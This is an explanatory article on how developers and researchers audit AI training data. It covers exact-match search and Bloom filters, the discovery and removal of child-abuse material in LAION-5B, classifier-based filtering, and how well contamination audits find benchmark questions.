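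A count of zero means that the exact string does not occur in the indexed text, barring a software fault. But infini-gram mini matches every character exactly, including case, so a search for "nerve agent" does not find "Nerve agent" or the same two words with a line break between them. The searcher can try variants, but if each word of a ten-word phrase could take either of two forms, there are 1,024 versions to try. Shorter strings match more variants but also more unrelated text. When Xu and colleagues searched for the test question "Where do you buy vegetables?", they found it in unrelated dialogue.

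The compressed index is also bad at finding documents that contain two different terms, because it would have to trace every match back to its place in the original text. The larger infini-gram index finds such documents efficiently. O'Brien and colleagues' stronger filter removed documents with two or more listed terms, so an auditor checking its results would need the larger index or a full pass through the corpus.

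*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that traces a language model's output back to its training data, which runs to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). The program looks for the longest passages of the output that occur word for word in the data, then ranks the documents that contain them. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports testing this program on code with renamed variables. On snippets of 7 tokens, it did better than the paper's own method, because snippets that short rarely include a renamed variable. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than the paper's method on a 100-point scale for how close to the top of the results the true source appears. Each new name breaks the snippet into shorter pieces, which many other programs also contain. Someone searching a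 corpus for a known piece of malware could therefore miss a working copy in which only the variable names differ.

### Counts and Bloom filters

A complete count can settle some claims of absence. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) describes tools for counting what large corpora contain, and reports the time and cost of running them on C4, a public corpus of web pages. Basic statistics took six and a half minutes and about $1 on a rented machine with 224 processors. Breaking the text down by web domain took three and a half hours and $33. If a corpus records where each document came from, a developer can use this breakdown to show that none came from a particular website, though the corpus may still contain copies of the site's pages taken from elsewhere. To search for phrases, the tools use Elasticsearch, which takes a few days to index a large corpus, is expensive to keep running, and in this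 version finds only exact matches.

A Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom described in 1970, takes less space because it only tests whether a string is present. It starts as a long row of bits, all set to 0. For each string in the corpus, several hash functions (formulas that turn a string into a seemingly random number) each pick a position in the row, and the program sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a string, the program uses the same hash functions to find its positions. If any of those bits is still 0, the string cannot be in the corpus, because adding it would have set that bit to 1. If all of them are 1, either the string is in the corpus or other strings have set the same bits.

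So "not present" is always right for the exact string, and "present" is sometimes wrong. With *m* bits, *n* stored strings and *k* hash functions, the probability of a false "present" is about

(1 − e<sup>−*kn*/*m*</sup>)<sup>*k*</sup>.

A Bloom filter with ten bits per string and seven hash functions wrongly reports a match for 0.8% of strings that are not in the corpus. With twenty bits and fourteen functions, the rate drops to about 0.007%. A developer who looks up 10,000 phrases at ten bits per string, none of which is in the corpus, will get about 80 false alarms. The developer can check those in a slower index.

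For the invented corpus, a Bloom filter of whole documents needs 125 megabytes, but it detects only exact copies of those documents. To search for passages, the developer can store every run of ten words, perhaps 80 billion of them, in about 100 gigabytes. She then looks up each ten-word run in the passage she is checking. If even one comes back as "not present", the corpus does not contain the passage word for word, because an exact copy would include every run. The corpus could still contain a dangerous protocol with one word changed in the middle, which would make up to ten of the original's runs come back as "not present".

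### Fingerprints of known images

Programs compare images by their hashes, or fingerprints. A cryptographic hash such as MD5 changes completely if a single pixel changes. It almost never matches two different images by accident, but it misses every copy that someone has resized or compressed. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, reflects the image's visual pattern, so an altered copy usually has a similar hash. The searcher decides how similar two hashes must be to count as a match. A looser threshold catches more altered copies but produces more false matches, which is why Amazon reported so many.

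A cryptographic comparison takes little computation once the fingerprints exist, but a perceptual search has to fetch every image and calculate a new fingerprint for it. Thiel told Hendrix in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023) that the PhotoDNA service the Stanford Internet Observatory used allowed five queries a second by default. At that rate, checking LAION-5B's 5.85 billion entries would take 37 years.

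### How Thiel searched LAION-5B

LAION had tried to keep abuse images out by using CLIP, a model that measures how well a text describes an image, to compare each picture with keywords for unwanted content. Thiel told Hendrix that some of the keywords made little sense. "Underaged", for example, is a legal concept that an image model was unlikely to have learned. He thought LAION could have filtered out every known abuse image during the crawl if it had worked with a child-protection organisation. LAION's lead engineer, Richard Vencu, wrote in a public chat in 2021 that there was "no guarantee all of them are out", according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023).

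People had looked for such images before Thiel did. In August 2022 someone reported a suspicious caption to Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets. Seven months later, an engineer who had worked on LAION-5B replied that the link was dead and that they had removed it anyway. After the AI researcher Alex Champandard tweeted about the dataset, Margaret Mitchell, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, wrote that people had spent a lot of time and energy looking for abuse images and that "none has been found". Thiel's first attempt, on a sample from an outside party, also produced no matches, although the dataset contained at least a thousand instances.

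Thiel then sent PhotoDNA the links of the entries most likely to be instances. LAION had published a classifier's estimate of how likely each image was to be unsafe for work, and he chose the entries with the highest estimates or with suspicious keywords. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection reviewed the matches and removed false ones. He then searched for images similar to the confirmed matches using the dataset's embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for images with similar content. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that PhotoDNA found 27 matches in the first segment of one part of the dataset, and that searches for the nearest neighbours of these 27 returned 2,773 results. Across the dataset, this method gave him hundreds of thousands of new candidates to check.

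PhotoDNA recognises only images on its list, so Thiel (2023) ran the unrecognised candidates through a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, and sent the highest-scoring ones to the Canadian centre. He also compared the cryptographic fingerprints in the dataset with those held by the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. His paper, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, reports many hundreds of known instances and also "many new candidates" that outside parties then verified and that checking against the lists alone would have missed.

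404 Media reports 3,226 suspected instances, 1,008 of which outside parties validated. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the Observatory examined more than 32 million entries, about half a percent of the dataset. A random sample of that size would have contained only about a dozen of the 2,236 suspect links that LAION later removed. Searching where instances were likely was therefore a far better way to refute a claim of absence than random sampling.

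Thiel thought he had undercounted. About 30% of the links he checked were dead, so a model might have trained on images that nobody could check any more. For that reason alone, he estimated that the true number was 30% to 50% higher, and his "gut feeling" was that it was two to five times what he had found.

### The 2024 re-release

In August 2024 LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B. LAION could search every entry because it had computed cryptographic fingerprints of the images in early 2023, to protect users against attackers who replace the image behind a link. The Canadian centre's list of 14 million fingerprints matched 1,129 links, the Internet Watch Foundation's list matched the 18 already described, and 3,114 fingerprints from Thiel matched 1,714. Many links appeared on more than one list, so the total was 2,236 distinct links.

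The organisations' lists were incomplete, together accounting for at most 1,147 of the 2,236 links. LAION found the remaining links, at least 1,089 and nearly half the total, only because Thiel had searched the dataset himself. Some of the links he found may not lead to abuse images, and others may lead to altered copies of listed images, which a cryptographic hash cannot match. Even so, a developer who had used only the organisations' 16.2 million fingerprints would have removed about half of the 2,236 links and could truthfully have announced that no match remained.

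LAION argued from its count that there are one or two thousand suspect links in total, and that claims of many thousands are wrong. Capture-recapture offers a rough check. The Canadian list matched about 620 of Thiel's 1,714 links, or 36%. If it matched the same share of all suspect links, its 1,129 matches imply a total of about 3,100, including roughly 900 that are on neither list. This estimate is too low if the images Thiel found were more likely than others to be on the Canadian list, which is likely because he used the centre's services. It is too high if many of his candidates were not abuse images.

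LAION also removed entries that were not on any list. For the standard version of Re-LAION-5B, it deleted 65 million entries that had an unsafe score above 0.95 and suspicious keywords in the caption. LAION says it chose 0.95 because nearly all the matches scored above 0.99 and none scored below 0.95, but its own record of the work lists 92 of Thiel's samples with scores below 0.95. This version also keeps high-scoring images whose captions contain no suspicious keywords. A stricter version, with 176 million fewer entries than the original, removes images with scores above 0.45. LAION expects this to eliminate "the majority" of explicit images.

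LAION distributes links, so the picture behind a link may change after LAION has checked it. A developer who downloads the dataset has to recompute each fingerprint and discard every image that differs from the original. Otherwise the model trains on a different set of pictures from the one LAION searched.

### Who may look

Most people cannot check for abuse images by reading a random sample, the method of the last two sections. According to 404 Media, viewing, searching for or possessing these images is a federal crime in the United States, even if done by accident. Canadian law makes exceptions for research, and the Canadian centre can view and verify images. The Internet Watch Foundation works under an agreement with British prosecutors. Two researchers at Purdue University have law-enforcement status and do this work in a secure facility with surveillance cameras.

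An image's fingerprint is added to a list only after someone with permission to view the image has seen it, so a newly made image is not on any list at first. Developers may also lack some of the existing lists. In *Is this pre or post the stanford report for CSAM?*, mattmdjaga asked about the filtering of a LAION dataset. A LAION member replied that filtering every example was impossible without people to review each image, and doubted that LAION had all the American centre's fingerprints.

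The law also makes it hard to publish the evidence. If LAION had deleted only the suspect links, anyone with the old version could have compared the two versions and obtained a list of links to abuse images. LAION also deleted tens of millions of harmless links to hide the suspect ones, which is safer but prevents outsiders from checking which links it thought led to abuse images.

American online services must report abuse images they become aware of, but they don't have to look for them. A company that has reported nothing may therefore never have searched. Bryce Westlake, who teaches forensic science, told 404 Media that society will accept only datasets with none of these images. He considers that impossible, and said companies therefore think it better "that people just don't know".

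Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) predicted that more finds would follow, because the Stanford researchers had examined only a small portion of the material. In October 2025 the Canadian centre announced that it had found abuse images in NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 pictures that researchers use to build nudity detectors. 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images* reports more than 120 images of identified or known victims, while Taylor's *Dataset used to train AI models contains child sex abuse images* (2025) reports images of more than 120 victims. The centre found more than 250 academic works that had used or cited the collection. This wide use was weak evidence that the collection was clean, because most users had no lawful way to check for abuse images.

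Amazon's reports, which became news in early 2026, show that a search can remove material from one dataset but do little about its source. According to NewsX's *How Did Amazon Detect So Much Child Sexual Abuse Material*, nearly all the matches came from outside data such as public web pages. Amazon gave so little detail about where it had found them that the American centre called the reports "inactionable". Other developers who crawl the same pages may collect the same images.

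### Classifiers and captions

When developers have no list of known instances, or do not trust the one they have, they run a classifier over every item, because a classifier can recognise instances that nobody has listed. LAION measured its unsafe-image classifier as 96.1% accurate on 3,000 labelled pictures. If it were equally accurate on the full dataset, it would have misjudged about 230 million of the 5.85 billion entries. The accuracy figure does not show how many of those would be unsafe images passed as safe. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) found that current detectors could not remove all pictures of children from a dataset. The criteria for most harmful content are far more complex than "contains a child".

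A classifier also covers only the part of an item that it examines. In *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues audited the captions in two LAION datasets. They lacked the resources to score every caption, so they drew 100,000 from each of the datasets' 160 files, 16 million in all, and ran them through a program that detects hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. In the larger dataset, which has more than two billion English captions, the program rated 0.34% of the sample as probably hateful. They then removed every entry whose image scored 0.5 or more on LAION's unsafe scale, the threshold that LAION recommended. This removed only about three in ten of the captions rated probably hateful. The program still gave that rating to 0.24% of the remaining captions, which would be about five million in the whole dataset.

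The figure of five million depends on what the program classifies as hateful. It gave a political headline about spending on illegal immigrants a score of 0.90, which many readers would dispute. But Birhane and colleagues also read some of the captions and found text about sexual violence against women paired with inoffensive pictures. An image filter cannot catch such captions, however accurate it is.

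They also warn against applying one dataset's rate to another. From a sample of the smaller dataset, they estimated that the larger one held at most 7.1 million hateful, targeted or aggressive captions, but from a sample of the larger one, they estimated 7.9 to 8.6 million. The smaller dataset had a lower rate, possibly because LAION required a closer match between image and caption when building it.

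Birhane and colleagues recommended filtering on text and images together. LAION withdrew both datasets in December 2023 because of the abuse images. The filter for Re-LAION-5B does use captions, but its keywords come from child-protection organisations. LAION applies them only to images with high unsafe scores, so a hateful caption next to a harmless photograph would still pass.

### Reading every test question

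Some test sets are small enough for people to read every item. Readers can look for any kind of fault, including ones that no list or classifier covers, so the only uncertainty is how many faults they overlook. Three experts reviewed each candidate problem for SWE-bench Verified, but at least 82 flawed problems were still accepted.

FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI, is an even clearer case. Mathematicians wrote its few hundred very difficult problems, and other mathematicians reviewed all of them before release. Even so, Epoch AI published a corrected version in June 2026, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

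Wrong answers to problems that are hard even for specialists are difficult to spot, because a reviewer can be sure of an answer only by solving the problem herself. If she follows the author's solution instead, she may accept the same mistake. A person in a photograph is much easier to spot, so checking every item may be good evidence that one property is absent but poor evidence that another is absent.

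A second check of a small random sample can show that the first reading was poor. If 42% of the problems have errors and a new reviewer recognises every error, the chance that she finds none in ten random problems is 0.4%. If she recognises only one error in five, the chance of finding none rises to 42%, so a clean result would be weak evidence that the benchmark is free of errors.

The correction was done by reading the problems, which could miss errors, so at least 42% of the problems had one. If it found nine in ten of the faulty problems, about 5% of the original problems still have an undetected error.

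## How well do audits detect test questions in training data?

Even a test without errors is of little use if its questions are in the training data, so developers audit that data for contamination. The usual audits are good at finding word-for-word copies, but they miss most questions reworded, translated or rebuilt around the same solution. Recent experiments suggest that these versions can raise scores about as much as exact copies do.

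### The standard audit

The usual audit compares runs of consecutive words. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which presents a training corpus translated into 36 languages, describes a typical version and traces the practice to the developers of GPT-3 in 2020:

1. The developer normalises each test question, for example by deleting punctuation and capital letters, and splits it into words or tokens.
2. A program extracts every run of *n* consecutive words, called an *n*-gram, and stores the runs in an index. In this case *n* ranged from 8 to 13.
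3. The program treats each training document in the same way and looks up its runs in the index.
4. The developer removes the matching text or the whole document.

The program indexes the small test set rather than the huge corpus, so it needs only one pass through the corpus. A developer who has already trained the model can't remove the matching text, but can rescore the model on only the questions that had no match.

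Developers don't agree on how long a matching run of text should be. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nine model releases and found lengths from 10 to 20, while OpenAI searched for matching 50-character strings for GPT-4. Only the report on Google's Gemini 2.5 mentioned a check based on meaning, and it gave no details.

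An invented question shows why the length matters: "A ferry leaves the harbour at noon and sails north at 20 kilometres per hour. How far has it gone by half past three?" It has 24 words, which contain 17 runs of eight words and 12 of thirteen. Suppose five documents in the corpus have something in common with this question.

| Document in the corpus | Longest shared run | 13-word audit | 8-word audit | 6-word audit | 3-word audit |
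|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | 24 words | Match | Match | Match | Match |
| A copy with the speed changed to 25 | 12 words | None | Match | Match | Match |
| A forecast of "winds out of the north at 20 kilometres per hour" | 6 words | None | None | Match | Match |
| "A ship sets out at midday, heading north at 20 km/h. What distance has it covered at 3:30 pm?" | 3 words | None | None | None | Match |
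| A French translation | 1 word | None | None | None | None |

Changing one number in the question makes the 13-word audit miss it. The 8-word audit catches that version but misses the paraphrase. No run length would catch the paraphrase without also catching the weather forecast, because the forecast shares a longer run of words with the question than the paraphrase does. Runs of three words would also match a huge number of other pages, because phrases like "how far has" are so common.

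*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) tested whether matching runs of ten words could detect rephrased or translated questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The method detected neither. The same study trained Llama 2 models on rephrased questions from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and reports that scores rose from 28.7 to as high as 95.3. The original model had five worked examples in its prompt and the retrained ones had none, so the comparison, if anything, understates the gain.

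The order of auditing and translation also matters. For a training experiment, *MultiSynt/MT* audited the English documents before using their translations. Searching the translations for the English questions could have missed copies, which would have been in Finnish or Greek by then. *MultiSynt/MT* did not decontaminate the corpus it released, so anyone who downloads it has to run their own audit.

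### Searching by meaning

Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the data it trains the model on. They looked for semantic duplicates, which are training items with the same content as a test item but different wording. They searched about 260 gigabytes, consisting of all the post-training data, which teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems, and a random 1% of the pretraining data, which is mostly web text.

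They converted every text and test question into an embedding, a list of numbers like those Thiel used to find similar images. For each question, they took candidates from the 0.1% of texts with the closest embeddings, usually 100 from each of five datasets. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether each candidate was a duplicate, and a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, checked the pairs that Flash had flagged.

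They found at least one semantic duplicate for 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest website, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. They call these figures lower bounds, because the judge misses some duplicates and they did not search most of the corpus.

To measure the judge's errors, the researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand:

| Pairs, as people labelled them | How the judge treated them |
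|---|---|
| Same task, in the same or different words | Counted at least 96% as duplicates |
| Training item covers the test item and more, CodeForces | Missed 30.4% |
| Training item covers the test item and more, MBPP | Missed 16.5% |
| Not duplicates | Counted at most 5.5% as duplicates |

The last row matters because one false positive among 100 candidates is enough to make a problem look contaminated. If the judge wrongly flagged 1.4% of non-duplicates, and its errors were independent, about 76% of problems would appear to have a duplicate even if none did. Such errors cannot explain the MBPP result, because about 40% of a random sample of candidates turned out to be duplicates, far more than the errors would produce. Duplicates are much rarer for CodeForces, and a hand-check of a few dozen non-duplicates cannot distinguish an error rate of 1.4% from zero. The second judge will have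 removed some false positives, but the hand-checked rates are for the first judge only. Duplicates of CodeForces problems certainly exist, and some of the published examples are plain rewordings, but 75.9% is a lower bound only if very few false positives got past both judges.

The definition of a duplicate is a larger source of uncertainty. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. Among 1,150 confirmed CodeForces pairs, 63.2% had different problem statements and shared only the algorithm. Near-verbatim restatements, paraphrases and translations into another human or programming language made up about 27%. In a sample of MBPP pairs, the figures were 42.9% and about 30%.

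One MBPP exercise is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The matching training item is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second. The training item might well count as good preparation rather than a leaked test question. If duplicates included only rewordings and translations, fewer test problems would be contaminated, but the shares of pairs don't show how many fewer, because one problem can have several duplicates.

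### What the standard methods caught

Spiesberger and colleagues then took the duplicates they had confirmed and applied the methods developers had described in their own reports. The table shows the share of these duplicates each method would have removed.

| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Matching 50-character strings, as for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| 13-word runs, as for GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
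| Olmo 3's own procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

Olmo 3's developers had already removed many overlapping documents, so the word-overlap methods were tested largely on documents that another word-overlap method had left in. These percentages therefore don't measure the methods' recall on all contamination, since they leave out any exact copies deleted before the study began. They do show that combining several methods of the same kind adds little, because all of them miss the same rewordings.

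Olmo 3's developers reported scores on ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles. The study also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of these puzzles in the dataset used for reinforcement learning, the last stage of training. A standard audit finds exact copies most easily, so the most likely explanation is that the audit did not compare this dataset with ZebraLogic. The developers have since corrected the error.

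Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that last stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the rise. But the score had risen more than twice as much in the stage before, from 18% to 28.4%, and they found no duplicates in that stage's data. The timing therefore can't show how much of the later rise came from the copies, and an experiment that adds copies on purpose is better evidence of their effect.

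### How duplicates change scores

Spiesberger and colleagues ran several such experiments using ZebraLogic, MBPP and MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries in which the model has to identify the killer. They divided each test in half, trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of the questions in one half (the "seen" questions), and tested it on the original questions in both halves. They made the semantic duplicates themselves, for instance by writing a new story around the same clues. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write the reasoning so that Olmo 3 could learn from worked solutions.

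The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, with seen questions before the slash and unseen questions after it. For semantic duplicates, it shows the best version tested.

| Test | Before | After exact copies | After semantic duplicates | After similar texts that were not duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 87.5 / 87.9 | 65.3 to 68.6 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 39.2 / 36.2 | 22.9 |
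| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 | 48.8 |

Training on semantic duplicates of MuSR questions raised scores on that benchmark as much as training on exact copies. The duplicates raised scores just as much on MuSR questions the model had not seen in any form. Spiesberger and colleagues call such a gain shallow generalization when it does not extend to related tests, and here scores on TrueDetective, another set of detective puzzles, stayed flat.

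The other two tests gave weaker results. Semantic duplicates hardly helped on ZebraLogic, and one way of making them lowered the score by more than eight points. About half of the supposedly unseen puzzles were already in Olmo 3's training data. On MBPP, the score on unseen questions rose by 7.2 points, which could be due to chance because it is about one and a half times the standard error if the two scores are treated as independent. Semantic duplicates of MBPP also raised the score on a related programming test, HumanEval, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks more like learning to program than like shallow generalization.

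A model that trains on little except duplicates is not a realistic case, so the researchers also tried a smaller dose. They trained three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, and then repeated the training with 500 of the examples replaced by semantic duplicates of MuSR mysteries, four for each of 125 mysteries. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated models did better on the unseen mysteries:

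| Model | Clean training | With semantic duplicates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 11.4 points |

The two versions of Olmo 3 scored the same after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the clean model's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. The Qwen results are stronger evidence because both Qwen models improved with clean training and improved more with the duplicates.

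Spiesberger and colleagues estimated a rate of four duplicates per question in 10,000 examples for MBPP, whose exercises are so basic that equivalents are very common. They found only a few duplicates per problem for CodeForces and none for MuSR. The experiment also duplicated all 125 mysteries at once, which made murder mysteries 5% of the training examples. It shows that semantic duplicates can inflate a score at this concentration, but how much they have inflated the published scores of large models is still unknown.

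The flat scores on TrueDetective are weak evidence too. Olmo 3 got 28% on it before any of this training, and random guessing gets about 24%. When a model can barely do a test, its score may not rise even if the model has improved.

Even so, the MuSR result shows a problem with correcting a score by leaving out the contaminated questions, which assumes that copies affect only the questions they copy. After training on exact copies of half the MuSR questions, scores rose by more than 20 points on both halves, to 87.9% on the copied questions and 87.3% on the others. An auditor who knew exactly which questions had been copied would compare those two scores and wrongly conclude that the copies had almost no effect.

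The line between contamination and ordinary preparation is also unclear. In Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments, texts that were only similar to the test questions did not help. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) did find an effect of similarity in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, where they trained models from scratch on 70 billion tokens. They ranked web pages by how well their vocabulary matched that of seven tests and kept between 20% and 80% of the pages. The closer the match, the higher the average score on those seven tests, while the average on four other tests showed no such trend. Few people would call a page contaminated because it shares an exam's vocabulary, but selecting such pages changed the scores. An audit that finds no duplicates therefore does not show that the developer chose the training data without regard to the test.

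### What the search for MuSR duplicates can rule out

Spiesberger and colleagues compared the MuSR mysteries with the texts they had embedded, and the closest match had a similarity of around 0.4 out of a maximum of 1. They read the top matches and found no duplicates or puzzles of the same kind.

For the post-training data this is fairly good evidence of absence, because the search covered all of it. However, the method might not have recognised a duplicate. In the programming tests, fewer than 1% of candidates with a similarity below 0.35 were duplicates, but this may not hold for long stories. The researchers compared their own synthetic duplicates with the originals, and report that embeddings usually separated them better than measures of word overlap did.

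The same result is much weaker evidence about the pretraining data, because the search covered only 1% of it. Even if duplicates were scattered singly and the researchers would have recognised every one in their sample, the full pretraining data could still contain about 298 duplicates at 95% confidence.

MuSR has only 250 murder mysteries. If the pretraining data contained one duplicate of each, the search would still have had an 8% chance of sampling none of the duplicates, so its result does not rule out this much duplication.

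The limit is higher under less favourable assumptions. If the method recognised only 80% of duplicates, the limit would be about 373. If each document with duplicates contained ten of them, as might happen where someone had posted a batch of puzzles, it would be nearly 3,000. The limit doesn't cover Olmo 3's long-context data, a separate collection of long documents, because the search left it out.

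Spiesberger and colleagues write at one point that MuSR has no natural semantic duplicates "in the Olmo 3 corpus", but a 1% sample cannot support that claim. Their fine-tuning experiment does not depend on the claim, because they drew the clean training examples from post-training data that they had searched completely, and any duplicates in the pretraining data would have affected the clean and contaminated models alike.

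### Two developers' audits

Two reports from 2026 describe audits in unusual detail. *K2-Horizon* (2026) covers six open language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The developers scanned all their training data with a refined version of the standard audit, which looks for matching runs of eight tokens. The program extends each match as far as it will go in both texts, then scores the overlap. Rare runs count for more than common ones, which helps with cases like the weather forecast, and short questions have to match more closely than long ones. The developers removed every document that scored at least 0.85 out of 1.

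They scanned for 208 tests but removed documents only for the 18 on which they report results. Anyone who uses another test on these models would have to consult the scan or repeat it. They removed 88,625 documents, mostly because of MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, which accounted for 84.6% of the matches. They had not finished removal for two further datasets when they compiled those numbers.

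*K2-Horizon* states that the audit will not find paraphrased or translated test questions. This gap is especially serious for this corpus. About 10 trillion tokens of the pretraining data are synthetic, and the public web datasets that the developers added consist largely of rephrased pages, translations into English and questions generated from web pages. If an original page quoted a test question, rephrasing the page would have produced a duplicate that the audit can't detect.

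*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report from NVIDIA, describes an audit that can find some paraphrases. The developers reduced each post-training example to its problem statement and deleted standard phrases that recur throughout a dataset. They compared the remaining text with every test question, both by shared runs of words and by embeddings. They then had a language model check the closest pairs for copies, paraphrases and leaked answers or methods, as distinct from mere similarity of style, and rate how serious any contamination was. They removed the examples that it judged severely contaminated.

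The audit was also tested on more than 10,000 altered versions of questions from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and GPQA Diamond, generated for the purpose and mixed with a similar number of harmless texts on the same subjects. The 13 kinds of alteration included scrambled characters, cropping, paraphrase, translation and more abstract restatement. The judge recognised 87.5% of the altered Terminal-Bench questions and 79.1% of the altered GPQA Diamond questions, and it wrongly flagged only one harmless text.

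| | *K2-Horizon* | *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* |
|---|---|---|
| Data covered by the audit | All training data | Post-training data |
| Method | Runs of 8 tokens, with a score for the overlap | Runs of words, embeddings and a judge |
| Known misses | Paraphrases and translations | 12.5% and 20.9% of altered questions |
| Contaminated share of documents or examples | At most 0.026% in any dataset | About 0.09% overall |
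| Share of test questions with a match | Not given | 6.0% |

NVIDIA's audit removed 20,671 examples. If it found real contamination as often as it found the altered questions, it missed roughly 3,000 to 5,500 more. As with any planted instances, this estimate depends on how closely the altered questions resemble the real ones. An average over 13 kinds of alteration also depends on how many of each kind the developers made, so a separate figure for each kind would be more useful to an auditor. If the two percentages describe only the judge, the complete audit misses more, because it also misses any questions that drop out before the judging stage.

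### Few documents, many questions

Developers often report the share of training documents that were contaminated, which is nearly always tiny. NVIDIA's audit removed about 0.09% of the training examples, but these matched 1,808 test questions, or 6.0% of the questions in the 30 tests it covered. The first percentage is much smaller because it is a share of the training corpus, which is vastly larger than the tests.

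In the invented corpus of 100 million documents, one copy of each question in a 1,000-question test would contaminate 0.001% of the documents and 100% of the test. *K2-Horizon*'s highest rate for any dataset, 0.026%, would amount to 26,000 documents in that corpus, enough for 26 copies of each question. But those documents could also all contain the same question, which would leave the test almost unaffected. *K2-Horizon* reports 117,227 matches with MMLU in 66,296 documents, but the number of MMLU questions involved can't be determined from either number.

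The share of affected questions is more useful because it gives a rough estimate of the effect on the score. Suppose a model correctly answers 60% of the questions it hasn't seen and 95% of those it has. If it has seen 6% of the test, its score is 62.1%, about two points too high. If it has seen half, as with ZebraLogic, its score is 77.5%. This calculation, like rescoring, leaves out any gain on the unseen questions. An average share can also hide a badly affected test. NVIDIA found matches in 22 of the 30 tests, and a 6.0% average could mean a little contamination in each of those 22 or a great deal in one.

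### The argument from dates

Some developers and test-makers rely on dates instead of a search. If someone wrote a question after the developer had finished collecting the training data, nobody can have copied it into that data. Outsiders can use this argument even when the data are secret. For exact copies, it is sounder than any search because it doesn't depend on recognising them.

Showing that a question is too new to be in the training data requires a cutoff date that covers every stage of training. Developers usually announce the cutoff date for the web pages in the pretraining data, but they may add more material in later stages. The ZebraLogic puzzles, for example, were in the data for Olmo 3's last stage of training. A question can therefore be newer than every web page in the corpus and still be in the training data.

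A test question's date also doesn't rule out older equivalents in the training data. MBPP appeared in 2021, and one of its exercises asks for a program that reverses only the vowels in a string. Spiesberger and colleagues found a Java program in the pretraining sample that does the same thing. A note at the top dates it to 2018, so it wasn't copied from MBPP. The exercise was a common one, and anyone who set it again tomorrow would be writing a new question whose solution is already in the training data.

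Some tests change regularly so that their questions will be too new to appear in the training data. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, has new questions every year, and *K2-Horizon* reports no matches with either of the 2025 exams. The developers removed 966 documents that matched GSM8K and 1,462 that matched MATH-500, both older collections of mathematics problems. This fits the idea that new questions are safer, but it is thin evidence. The two AIME exams have only 30 questions in total, so there were far fewer chances of a match. GPQA Diamond, which is older than the 2025 exams, had no matches either. The developers were still generating training data in 2026, after the 2025 questions had become public, so dates alone can't explain the result. The audit would also have missed any reworded questions.

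Writing new questions also does little to prevent the kind of gain that Spiesberger and colleagues found on MuSR. The model had never trained on the mysteries used to test it, but its score on them still rose by about 20 points because it had trained on others of the same type. A yearly competition has the same weakness if its questions follow a familiar pattern and the training data include many from past years. The score on the new questions then fairly measures how well the model does on that competition, but it is a poor guide to the model's mathematical ability in general.

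Spiesberger and colleagues recommend regularly renewed tests because the questions are harder to duplicate. They also want developers to report results on a second test from the same field. If a model improves on the first test but not the second, it has probably learned the first one. This comparison only works if the model already scores well above chance on the second test, which was not the case with TrueDetective in their experiment.

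## What can be verified without reading the data?

Most developers do not let outsiders read their training data. An outsider who doubts a claim that the data contains no harmful items can test the trained model for traces of them, send the developer a search to run on the corpus, or ask for cryptographic evidence of what the model trained on.

### Membership inference

A membership inference test estimates whether a model was trained on a particular item. Models get better at predicting the texts they train on, so the simplest test measures how well the model predicts each token of a text and treats an unusually predictable text as a probable training item.

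Some texts are easy for any model to predict, so the tester needs control texts that resemble the suspect ones but that she knows were not in the training data. A stronger method is to train extra "shadow" models with and without the suspect item and compare their outputs. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) traces this method to work by Reza Shokri and others. Training shadow models is rarely affordable for a large language model. Training items are also harder to detect in large models, because these models train on huge datasets only a few times over.

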